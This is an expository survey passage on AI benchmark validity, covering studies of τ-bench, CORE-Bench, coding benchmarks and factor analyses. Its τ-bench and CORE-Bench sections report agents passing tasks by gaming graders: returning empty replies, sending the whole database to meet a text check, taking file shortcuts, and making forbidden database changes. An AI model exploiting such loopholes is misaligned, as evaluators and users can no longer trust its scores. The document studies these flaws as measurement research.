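The review does not support the claim in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) that many benchmarks are "largely useless" because they lack validity or evidence of it. A paper can leave out the evidence for a good test, and Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of grade-school math. Their doubts are mainly about using it to measure "logical reasoning". The review also covers only conference papers up to 2024. It includes some early agent benchmarks, but not the ones that AI companies now use to advertise their models.

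### Comparing the rankings of 53 models

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether scores behave as the designers' claims imply. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best models barely beat mid-ranked ones, and four on which answer formatting seemed to drive the rankings. Every task was a single question and reply, so none of the benchmarks involved agents.

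The team gave benchmarks with similar stated aims the same label. There were four capability labels (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization) and seven safety labels, including bias, refusal of harmful requests, and over-refusal, which means refusing harmless ones. They then proceeded as follows:

1. Rank the models on each benchmark.
2. For every pair of benchmarks, calculate the correlation between the two rankings.
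3. Average the correlations between benchmarks that share a label. A high average is convergent evidence.
4. Average the correlations between benchmarks with different labels. If the labels stand for distinct things, this average should be lower, which is discriminant evidence.

They also compared answers to individual questions on the 37 benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong. Here they used a standard formula from educational testing:

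chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them twice, once using a single ability per model for both benchmarks and once using a separate ability for each. If separate abilities barely improve the predictions, the two benchmarks are probably measuring much the same thing. The table shows how much separate abilities improve AUC on average. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

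| Pair of benchmarks | Gain from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Same capability label (average) | 0.012 |
| Same safety label (average) | 0.032 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Scores on benchmarks with the same capability label correlated with each other, but only summarization was distinct from the other capabilities. Scores on a reasoning benchmark correlated about as strongly with scores on a knowledge benchmark as with scores on another reasoning benchmark. One reason may be that models could write at most five tokens on multiple-choice questions. This left most models no room to write out their reasoning, which could make a reasoning test behave more like a knowledge test.

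For the safety labels refusal, safety detection and bias, the correlations between benchmarks with the same label were often close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues do not blame the benchmarks for this, because "bias" may cover several largely unrelated things.

Desai and colleagues treat refusal and over-refusal as a success because models that scored well on one tended to score badly on the other. This is doubtful, since a model that refuses nearly everything will do well on refusal and badly on over-refusal, so both tests may be measuring the same caution with opposite scoring. The formula with one shared ability cannot represent an inverse relationship, so allowing separate abilities would produce a large gain even if there were only one trait. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores of some other benchmarks to avoid this problem, but they do not report doing so for these two.

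The method is more convincing on individual benchmarks. BBQ, a bias test, has questions like this one: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks, with a difference of 0.15 in average correlation. AI companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model.

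A benchmark's scoring format also affected the rankings. Among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared label did. But that comparison is weak, because all but one of the refusal benchmarks used a language model as the judge and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks did. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, did group with other multiple-choice tests.

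### Why general ability gets in the way

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability. In a group of children aged 5 to 15, spelling scores will correlate with running speed because older children are better at both. Similarly, larger and newer language models tend to be better at almost everything. To show that two tests measure different skills, a researcher needs models that are good at one and bad at the other.

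Suppose general ability accounts for 75% of the variance in every benchmark's scores, a specific skill for 10%, and noise for 15%. Two tests of the same skill will then correlate at 0.85, and two tests of unrelated skills at 0.75. With 53 models, each correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.1, so the difference would be easy to miss.

Now suppose the models are much closer in general ability, so that its contribution falls from 75 units of variance to 10 while the others stay at 10 and 15. The correlations become 20/35 = 0.57 for the same skill and 10/35 = 0.29 for unrelated skills. The skills are no more distinct than before, but the difference is much easier to see. This requires a large group of evenly matched models, but researchers usually assemble large groups by including small and old models.

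A statistical adjustment is the obvious alternative. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analyzed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and reasoning problems. Kearns first used conventional factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden abilities that could explain the correlations between tests. One factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. It rose with model size, and Kearns suspected that it mostly reflected size.

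Kearns therefore proposed a "structured capabilities" model, in which an AI model's size influences several hidden capabilities, and those capabilities, plus some error specific to each task, determine its scores. The link between capability and score is an S-shaped curve, because a score cannot fall far below guessing or rise above 100%. In the structured capabilities model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, so no single factor dominated.

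Kearns attributes this result to including model size, but it seems to come from the S-shaped curve. A version with the curve but without model size split the variance in almost the same way (41%, 37% and 14%). The new factors also still correlated with size. The model predicted held-out scores better than an existing method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the average improvement could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). The approach is promising, but Kearns has not yet shown that the capabilities it finds are real.

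Agent benchmarks have the same problem. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied twelve benchmarks on a public leaderboard, including Terminal-Bench, a banking benchmark related to τ-bench, and GDPval, which tests professional work. Developers rarely publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu used release dates instead. Across the 96 model configurations with complete scores, one factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance, and release date explained about half of the variation in that factor. Adjusting for date lowered the factor's share by about 15 percentage points, but the agent and professional-work benchmarks still did not form a separate factor.

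### What coding benchmarks leave out

Content validity is easier to check, because a reader can compare a benchmark's tasks with its claims. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary study that does this for nine benchmarks. All nine appeared in the reports that accompanied GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon. The researchers could not classify one of them, FrontierSWE, because its announcement contained too little information.

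| Benchmark | Ability it is meant to measure | Main score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | Pass rate |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Software engineering | Pass rate |
| SWE-Atlas | Software engineering (inferred) | Pass rate, rubrics |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software development (inferred) | Pass rate |
| FrontierCode | Coding (inferred) | Pass rate, weighted rubric |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Bug fixing (inferred) | Pass rate |
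| Terminal-Bench | Command-line use (inferred) | Pass rate |
| Vibe Code Bench | Web development (inferred) | Share of user workflows that work |

Only DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual stated their construct. For the other six, one of the researchers inferred it from the task descriptions, so a different reader might have chosen somewhat different labels.

A pass rate is the share of tasks on which an agent's solution meets the acceptance criteria, usually by passing automated tests. Some benchmarks have faulty tests, but even with faultless ones, a pass rate mostly measures the ability to implement what someone else has specified. According to Berndt and colleagues, it may miss the ability to understand requirements, design a system's architecture, review code and maintain existing software. An agent's code could pass every test and still be impossible for the next programmer to change.

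Two of the benchmarks are meant to cover more. SWE-Atlas has agents answer questions about a codebase, write tests and reorganize code, and it checks the results against written criteria. FrontierCode tests whether agents write code that a human reviewer would accept. Its rubric includes test quality and whether the agent kept to the scope of the task, and failing any essential criterion reduces the rubric score to zero.

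Rubrics require additional evidence because a language model often applies them, and its judgments have to be checked. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. Caban chose the papers partly to illustrate known problems, so the proportion may differ in the field as a whole.

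Berndt and colleagues say they have not shown any of the benchmarks to be invalid. SWE-bench Pro may be a good test of how well an agent turns a written issue into working code, but people misread its score when they take it as a measure of software development in general.

### Can a benchmark predict without a definition?

A company choosing a coding agent may not care what "software engineering" means, as long as the score predicts something useful. Cronbach and Meehl accepted this kind of argument, writing that an employer has no interest in whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a test with blocks may still predict job performance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly allows that a benchmark can detect a real improvement even if it is unsuitable as a label for a broad capability.

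This is a good reply, but it requires a different kind of evidence. Someone would have to choose an outcome outside the benchmark, such as the share of an agent's changes that maintainers merge and do not later undo. They would then have to show that the scores predict that share for new agents, not just for the ones used to work out the relationship.

The benchmark should also improve on the forecast that a general measure of ability gives. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), which examines tests of common sense, calls this incremental validity. Suppose a coding benchmark and a general index each correlate at 0.8 with the share of merged changes, and at 0.9 with each other. The index alone explains 64% of the variance in that share, and adding the benchmark raises this only to about 67%. A company that already has the index therefore learns very little from the benchmark, despite its correlation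 of 0.8.

Zhu ran a test of this kind, using other benchmarks instead of a real outcome. Three factors predicted held-out scores on the agent and professional-work benchmarks better than a single general factor did, although factor analysis had found no separate ability behind those benchmarks. The improvement was only about 4% of the variance in scores, and it reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, though those fit less well overall. These benchmarks therefore contain some useful information beyond general ability, but this test doesn't show whether that information helps to forecast results at work.

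Even a proven forecast is proven only for the conditions in which someone has checked it. Cronbach and Meehl observed that counselors often have to predict behavior in situations for which no correlation is available, and must then rely on a construct such as anxiety. A company that has tracked only merged bug fixes for a year is in the same position when it wants an agent to design a new system. It needs some account of which skills the benchmark tests and which of them the new work requires.

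## Whether "success" means success in the τ-bench customer-service test

Companies already use agents to answer customers, and τ-bench is a widely used test of that work. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) designed it to measure whether an agent can deal with a customer and operate a company's software while following the company's rules, and whether it can do so reliably. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Several teams have checked the airline tasks closely and found that agents often pass without doing the job and often fail without doing it badly.

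### One airline task from start to finish

In one of the paper's examples, a customer asks to change a basic economy flight, which the airline does not allow. The task runs like this:

1. A language model plays the customer. Hidden instructions give it a name, a goal and some preferences, and it opens the conversation with its request.
2. The agent has a written policy and 13 tools. It looks up the reservation in a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations.
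3. The policy forbids the change, so the agent has to refuse. It can offer to cancel the reservation and book a new flight instead.
4. If the customer agrees, the agent cancels the old booking and makes the new one. Both actions change the database.
5. When the customer has nothing more to ask, the model playing the customer sends a stop signal and the grader runs.

The grader carries out the reference solution on a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with what the agent left behind:

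reward = (final database matches) × (replies contain the required information)

Each factor is 0 or 1. This scoring works only if every task has exactly one correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues wrote the customers' instructions to leave no choice open. The software enforces some of the airline's rules. For example, it rejects a payment method that is not on the customer's profile. The agent has to apply other rules itself, such as the one in the policy that determines how many bags the customer must pay for.

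Some evidence suggests that the airline tasks test rule-following. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy, GPT-4o's airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. Its retail score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, probably because the retail rules are close to common sense. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that a reward of 1 may not be enough to show success. For example, an agent can pass even if it breaks the policy by changing an order without asking the customer to confirm.

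### The agent that does nothing

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returns empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50), beating an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. In those 19 tasks, the customer wants something the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct result is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes, and the grader gives it the same score as one that explains its refusal well.

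The tasks are reasonable, since a customer-service agent has to refuse some requests, but the silent agent scores 38% on them, so the baseline for other agents is 38% rather than zero. An agent that scores 60% has passed 30 tasks, and if 19 of those are refusals, it has solved only 11 of the 31 tasks that required action. GPT-4o without the policy scored far below the silent agent, presumably because it granted requests it should have refused.

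The problem is much smaller in the retail domain, where the silent agent passes about 6% of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues counted 5 retail tasks out of 115 that an empty run satisfies. When they corrupted a single database change in a run that had passed, its score dropped to zero. The grader is therefore good at catching wrong actions but weak on tasks that call for no action.

Zhu and colleagues found a second loophole in a few tasks, where the grader searches the agent's replies for a piece of text. An agent could pass these tasks by sending the customer the entire database.

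The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, built from cases like these, separates two requirements. Task validity means an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means the grader reports a success if and only if the agent has solved the task. Of the ten benchmarks assessed, seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity.

A weakness of the checklist is that an assessor can fill it in from a benchmark's documentation. Zhu and colleagues describe the silent agent as a failure of task validity, yet they give τ-bench all ten points for task validity in their detailed report. They award two of those points for correct reference answers and solvable tasks, citing the manual checks described in the τ-bench paper, but about half of the airline tasks turned out to have errors.

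### Errors in half the tasks

Rabanser and colleagues left the 24 faulty airline tasks out of their reliability study, using a list published in 2025 by Cuadron and colleagues, a team at Amazon. When Rabanser and colleagues compared results on the full set and on the 26 clean tasks, every agent was substantially more accurate on the clean tasks. Most agents were also substantially better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence more closely matched how often they succeeded.

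Wrong reference answers make a well-calibrated agent look overconfident. Suppose an agent reports 80% confidence on each of 50 tasks and solves 40 of them. If the grader wrongly fails 15 of those 40, the recorded success rate is 50%, and the agent appears to overestimate its success rate by 30 percentage points.

On the clean tasks, agents were not reliably more consistent between runs or more robust to rewording. Faulty tasks therefore do not explain why agents are inconsistent.

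### How reading the logs exposes faults

A fault in a benchmark usually produces an ordinary-looking score, so testers have to look at what happened during the runs. For example, the few-shot scaffold for τ-bench puts worked examples of customer conversations into the agent's prompt. Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for a full set of runs with it for their leaderboard, HAL, when an automated analysis of the logs found benchmark tasks among the examples. They withdrew the results. This contamination was unusual because the answers came from the scaffold rather than from the model's training data or a search.

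A second fault in HAL's τ-bench results lasted longer. The grader runs only when a conversation formally ends, either because the agent transfers the customer to a human or because the simulated customer sends a stop signal. HAL's generalist scaffold often sent one closing message and quit, and the simulated customer usually did not reply with the stop signal. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found that the grader had run on only 51% of the generalist's conversations, compared with 98% for a scaffold written for the benchmark. HAL had recorded the ungraded conversations as failures.

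Liu graded the missing conversations from the logs, without rerunning any agent. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution uses the database, the generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, which closed a 13-point gap between the two scaffolds. But most of the gain came from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database, and an agent can pass those by leaving the database unchanged. On tasks that required a change, accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%. Grading the missing conversations therefore gave the generalist more credit from another fault in the test, which is that agents can pass some tasks by doing nothing.

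Testers can't read thousands of long logs in full, so they have to choose which ones to read. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends reading a sample by hand before automating anything. The sample should include both passes and fails, along with deliberately chosen odd cases: successes after suspiciously few steps, runs that nearly hit a limit, and agents that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Searching for keywords is a quick next step, but it misses a lot. When Dubois and colleagues searched cybersecurity logs for refusals using words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", they found a few but missed refusals that contained none of the keywords. The later steps are to turn a vague question into specific signals and build an automated scanner, which people then have to check.

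The logs can also be wrong. τ-bench's grader runs the reference solution through the same software that records the agent's actions, so the grader's steps are listed with the agent's. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of HAL's 2,334 public airline logs. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, but the log showed the complete correct sequence of actions.

### The case study that doubled pass^5

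Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, sort the threats that logs can reveal into three groups:

- Internal validity: the score misstates the ability, for example because the agent looked up the answer or the grader rejected a correct one.
- External validity: the ability is real but does not carry over to ordinary use.
- Safety: the score hides harmful actions. An agent that books a flight with the wrong credit card gets the same zero as one that politely gives up.

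Their case study used runs of 13 models on the airline tasks. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks that stronger agents failed relatively more often than weaker ones, which suggests a fault in the task. The team then used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge from the logs whether failed runs had been correctly marked as failures, and checked every task by hand.

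They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks:

| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer conflicts with the policy | 9 | The agent is supposed to cancel a booking that the policy says it cannot cancel |
| Ambiguous instructions | 8 | The customer does not say which reservation to cancel |
| Database or grading error | 8 | The tool for upgrading a cabin changes only the price |

In the first group, an agent fails if it follows the rules and passes if it breaks them.

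Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%, which is why Kirgis and colleagues say the benchmark had under-measured capability by nearly 50%. However, 20.8% of 50 tasks is about 10 tasks, and 40.0% of 25 is also 10. The agents reliably solved almost the same number of tasks as before, and the score rose mainly because it no longer counted tasks they had little chance of passing five times in a row. The two averages imply a pass^5 of only 1.6% on the faulty tasks, but even a task that an agent passes half the time has a pass^5 of only about 3% (0.5⁵).

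The method also favors higher scores. The search started from tasks that nearly all agents failed, so dropping a task that was merely hard would raise the average too. The model judges had instructions to skip any run that had passed, so they could not find undeserved successes such as the silent agent's. Still, the main finding is probably right. Kirgis and colleagues learned of Amazon's list only after finishing their own, and the two lists agree on 41 of the 50 tasks, including 20 that both mark as faulty. The model judges were less reliable, since GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and the manual check confirmed only 23.

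To examine external validity, Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 sound tasks in which the simulated customer pushes for an exception to the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal pass^5 scores overall, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. That difference would matter to a company whose customers argue, although 13 tasks is a small sample.

### Errors that push scores in both directions

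A wrong reference answer lowers scores, and a reward for silence raises them. Each fault affects some agents more than others, so the faults can change rankings as well as averages. Suppose a careful agent and one that often stops replying when it is unsure both take a test of 100 tasks.

| Tasks | Careful agent: recorded → deserved | Silent agent: recorded → deserved |
|---|---|---|
| 60 sound tasks | 42 → 42 | 40 → 40 |
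| 20 with a wrong reference answer | 0 → 16 | 0 → 10 |
| 20 that call for a refusal | 14 → 14 | 20 → 8 |
| Total | 56 → 72 | 60 → 58 |

The silent agent leads by 4 points on the published scores and trails by 14 after the correction. Removing only the wrong reference answers would still leave it ahead.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is a successor to τ-bench that keeps the airline and retail domains and adds technical support for a phone company. A later release changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 saved conversations, 77 results flipped, some to pass and others to fail. The changes in models' scores ranged from −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

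Re-grading can introduce new errors. In the phone-support domain, the re-grading program misread four files and replayed the conversations without the customer's tools. Scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and the program printed them without a warning.

### Four graders, three meanings of success

A company that deploys an agent has no reference database to compare against, so it often has another model read and judge the conversation. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested whether such a judge can replace the built-in score. Agents built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini produced 2,160 conversations on τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks. Each conversation received four grades: the built-in score, a judgment by GPT-4.1 mini, a judgment by the same model with the policy document added, and a simple commitment check. The commitment check tests only whether the task called for a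 change to the database and whether the agent made one.

Two people also labeled 120 of the conversations without seeing the graders' verdicts. They judged separately whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it unchanged. The table shows how often each grader agreed with them, weighted to represent all the conversations.

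| Grader | Task | Policy | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in score | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| Model judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| Model judge with policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| Commitment check | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| Always answering "yes" | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

The model judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it read a conversation twice. But it agreed with the built-in score on only 56.2% of conversations, mostly because it passed 92.3% of those that the built-in score marked as failures.

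In one of them, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the policy did not allow the agent to cancel, and the agent canceled it. The judge passed the conversation because it ended pleasantly. The conversation failed the built-in scoring because the database was wrong, and it failed the commitment check because the task called for no change. The human labelers confirmed 11 forbidden changes of this kind, and the judge passed all 11, whether or not it was given the policy.

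The commitment check caught all 11 cases, but this is weak evidence that it works well, because Im counted a case only if the agent had made a change that the reference solution did not include, which is exactly what the check detects. A fairer test is the 53 conversations in which the labelers found any fault with the agent's decision to act. The check caught 24 of these and the built-in score caught 40. Most of the 29 conversations the check missed involved a change that the task did call for, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

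A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. With the policy document it passed none, but it was no more accurate, because it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the labelers considered correct on all three questions.

On policy compliance, no grader did better than answering "yes" every time. The two labelers, the author and a colleague, had a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.31, even after meeting to settle the criteria. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as compliance. They judged whether the final state complied with the policy, but a regulator might care about each step. Im cites a study by Rabinovich and colleagues of the same airline tasks, in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed the database broke the policy even though the final state was correct.

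"Success" on this benchmark can therefore mean at least three different constructs. An agent can satisfy the customer by breaking a rule, or leave the database correct after skipping a required check. Improving the grader's accuracy would not show which construct a company should care about. The built-in score is the best of the four at judging whether the agent handled the request, but it still wrongly passed about 7% of conversations and wrongly failed about 11%.

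### Can a model stand in for the customer?

A simulated customer is inexpensive to run, available at any hour, and able to repeat the same request as many times as pass^k requires. But it also makes mistakes. Yao and colleagues describe a simulated customer that approved the lamp an agent recommended without checking that the lamp had the required features. They argue that real customers do this too, and that a good agent should handle such mistakes.

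A real customer may be happy with a different lamp, but τ-bench counts only one final database as correct. If the simulated customer departs from its instructions, the agent can fail for doing what the customer asked. Barres and colleagues found a 40% error rate for simulated customers in the retail domain, including 12% that were critical.

The phone-support domain reduces the simulated customer's errors by giving the customer tools as well. The customer can switch airplane mode on or off or read the status bar on a simulated phone, so its answers depend on the state of the phone rather than on what the model makes up. The customer's error rate there was 16%, including 6% critical errors. Agents also succeeded about 20 percentage points less often when they had to guide the customer than when they controlled everything themselves, so dealing with a customer is a substantial part of what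 the test measures.

These error rates measure how well a simulated customer follows its script, not how closely the script resembles a real person. τ-bench's scripts give each customer settled preferences because the grader needs a single outcome, while real customers often decide as they go. Yao and colleagues also refined the scripts by running a GPT-4 Turbo agent and rewriting whatever proved ambiguous, which they acknowledge may have introduced a bias. A model, rather than real customers, wrote the hurried, misspelled messages that Rabanser and colleagues tested. A company could check the resemblance by comparing how often customers change their minds, leave out a detail or argue after a refusal in the simulated conversations and in a sample of its own.

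## CORE-Bench after its scores reached the ceiling

CORE-Bench takes its tasks from real research, so it needs no simulated customer. Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) used it to test whether agents can reproduce a paper's published results by running the paper's own code. People often fail at this. In a 2022 challenge, independent researchers fully reproduced only 18 of 28 machine-learning papers that came with code and data.

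On the hardest level, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent receives the code, the data and a README, which is a text file of instructions. A task runs like this:

1. The agent installs the software libraries that the code needs.
2. It works out which command produces the result in question, and runs it.
3. It searches the output, which may include tables, figures and whole PDF manuscripts, for the answers to one or more questions. A question might ask for a neural network's accuracy after ten rounds of training.
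4. It writes its answers to a file, and passes only if every answer is right.

Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times to establish the reference answers. They accepted numerical answers within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result of a further run should fall 95% of the time.

The test set has 45 papers from computer science, medicine and social science, all taken from CodeOcean, a site that hosts research code in ready-to-run packages. The team kept only papers whose code finishes within 45 minutes and starts with a fairly simple command. Alizadeh objects that the site is highly standardized, so the tasks may be easier than working with ordinary research code.

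The best agent in 2024, GPT-4o in a scaffold called CORE-Agent, passed 21% of the tasks. Agents often tried to install the same library repeatedly until they reached the spending limit, and raising the limit helped only a little.

### From 42% to 95% with the same model

In December 2025, the Princeton team announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that scores on the benchmark had reached the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% with CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini then ran it with Claude Code, and it scored 78%.

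Carlini also noticed that the grader was rejecting correct answers. When the three reference runs gave identical numbers, the prediction interval had no width, so a tiny rounding difference counted as a failure. Other questions had more than one reasonable reading. The team checked the answers by hand, marked eight tasks as correct and removed one whose dataset was no longer online, which brought the score to 95%.

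Changing the scaffold therefore added 36 points, and correcting the grading added another 17. The new scaffold also made the runs cheaper. Princeton's leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists a cost of $87 for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and at least $153 for the runs that scored 42% in CORE-Agent. But Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code, scoring 42% compared with 51% in CORE-Agent. The team suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models for Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

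### Faults in 31 of the 45 tasks

Some of the same researchers then searched the logs for other faults. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20; four tasks had both.

| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference answer | 1 | The question asks for the highest value on an axis, but the stored answer is the lowest |
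| Unclear or faulty question | 3 | The question does not specify which test dataset it means |
| Grading error | 7 | The grader rejects an unrounded number because the reference answer came from a figure with rounded values |
| Unsolvable task | 4 | The data are no longer available |
| Shortcut | 20 | The agent can find the answer without running the analysis |

An agent can take a shortcut when the answer, or something very close to it, is already in the files it receives. One task asked how many arguments about methods the defenders of a disputed study had made. The agent was supposed to run the paper's analysis, but a supplied table had a column marking each such argument as true or false, so it could count the rows with a single command. It would pass without reproducing anything, and its score would reflect skill at searching files.

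Nadgir and colleagues argue that such faults were hard to see before scores approached the ceiling, because weaker agents were still struggling to install the software. This explains the grading errors well, since nobody finds out that a grader rejects correct answers until agents produce some. It is less convincing for the shortcuts, because counting rows requires no installation. A weak agent could have done it too, although one that kept retrying a failed installation would never have looked. The designers could also have found some of the shortcuts before release by searching the supplied files for each reference answer.

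The team removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added 10. CORE-Bench v1.1 has 39 tasks, of which only 14 are unchanged from the original. Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent passed all 39, and five other systems passed 38 (97.4%). Removing the faulty tasks from τ-bench doubled a reliability score, but scores on CORE-Bench stayed high after the repair, so the high scores on the original did not depend on the shortcuts.

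On the repaired test, Opus 4.5 scored 82% with CORE-Agent and 90% with Claude Code, so the gap between the two scaffolds shrank from 36 points to 8. The repairs may not explain the whole change, because the runs may also have used different settings. But the original gap is no longer good evidence that Claude Code nearly doubles what Opus 4.5 can do.

### Nineteen tasks from other fields

Developers may have tuned their agents to the kinds of papers in the original benchmark. To check whether the high scores carry over, Nadgir and colleagues assembled CORE-Bench OOD (for "out of distribution"), with ten tasks from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science. They tested 12 systems on it, all using OpenAI's Codex CLI scaffold with different models and settings.

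| Tasks passed | Score | 95% interval | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 19 | 100% | 83.2% to 100% | 2 |
| 18 of 19 | 94.7% | 75.4% to 99.1% | 2 |
| 17 of 19 | 89.5% | 68.6% to 97.1% | 5 |
| 16 of 19 | 84.2% | 62.4% to 94.5% | 3 |

The intervals use Wilson's method, which matters for tests this small. The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n the number of tasks. For a perfect score it is zero, as if 19 successes proved that the system never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend Wilson's method or a Bayesian one instead. For a perfect score, Wilson's lower limit is:

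n ÷ (n + 1.96²) = 19 ÷ 22.84 = 83.2%

Nineteen tasks are enough to rule out a large drop in the success rate in new fields, because an agent that could reproduce only half of such papers would have practically no chance of passing all 19. The results are still compatible with a moderate drop, since an agent with a true success rate of 85% would pass all 19 about once in 22 attempts (0.85¹⁹ ≈ 0.046).

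The scores also cannot rank the systems. If two equally good agents get different results on exactly three tasks, there is a one-in-four chance that all three favor the same agent. Their scores would then be 19 and 16 if both passed every other task.

The scores may also be slightly too high. Nadgir and colleagues removed five tasks and regraded one after reading logs of failures from 12 Codex CLI runs, apparently the same runs that produced the scores. As on τ-bench, looking for faulty tasks among the failures tends to raise scores. Although the fields are new, the tasks follow the same format as the earlier ones, so the test provides little evidence about performance on messier research code.

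### Which model is better depends on the scaffold

Some systems scored far below the ceiling on the repaired benchmark. The table shows how many of 39 tasks two models passed when each ran in three scaffolds.

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Its maker's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 (100%) | 32 (82.1%) | 36 (92.3%), Claude Code |
| GPT-5.4 | 20 (51.3%) | 33 (84.6%) | 37 (94.9%), Codex CLI |

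Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 19 tasks in CORE-Agent, so a tester who used only that scaffold would conclude that Opus 4.6 is much better. In OpenCode, GPT-5.4 leads by one task. It also leads by one when each model runs in its maker's scaffold, but that compares two systems and cannot isolate the models. A one-task lead could easily be chance, so there is little evidence that GPT-5.4 is better in OpenCode, but chance cannot explain why Opus 4.6's 19-task lead disappeared.

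The logs show how a scaffold can cause a run to fail. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to find which group of patients had the highest median on a heart measurement. In CORE-Agent, it ran into broken file links and missed the script because it did not search one folder deeper. It took an answer from an unrelated document and stopped after 8 messages. In Codex CLI, the same model redirected the script's file paths, ran the original code and passed after 56 messages. GPT-5.4 failed 19 tasks in CORE-Agent and passed each of them in at least one other scaffold.

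The opposite happened with Opus 4.6 on a paper about sharing political news. It ran out of time in OpenCode trying to compile a package that the question did not require, but in CORE-Agent it installed what it needed and finished.

However, the scaffolds ran under different settings. CORE-Agent had five hours per task but fewer retries, while the other scaffolds had 45 minutes. Across the three models tested in OpenCode, nine of the 20 failures were timeouts. GPT-5.4 also ran at high effort in OpenCode and at medium effort in CORE-Agent. The comparison therefore reflects these settings as well as the scaffolds, and some of Opus 4.6's loss in OpenCode may be due to the shorter time limit.

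A scaffold's name does not fully describe it, because versions can differ. GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher in version 0.122 of Codex CLI than in version 0.130.0, where it ran fewer commands and wrote a quarter as much text.

Opus 4.5 passed 32 tasks with each of two scaffolds, CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but failed only one task with both. Nadgir and colleagues point out that choosing the best scaffold for each task would have given Opus 4.5 a perfect score. Some of that gain would come from having several attempts, so it overstates how much the scaffolds complement each other.

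### Twenty papers, with and without an agent

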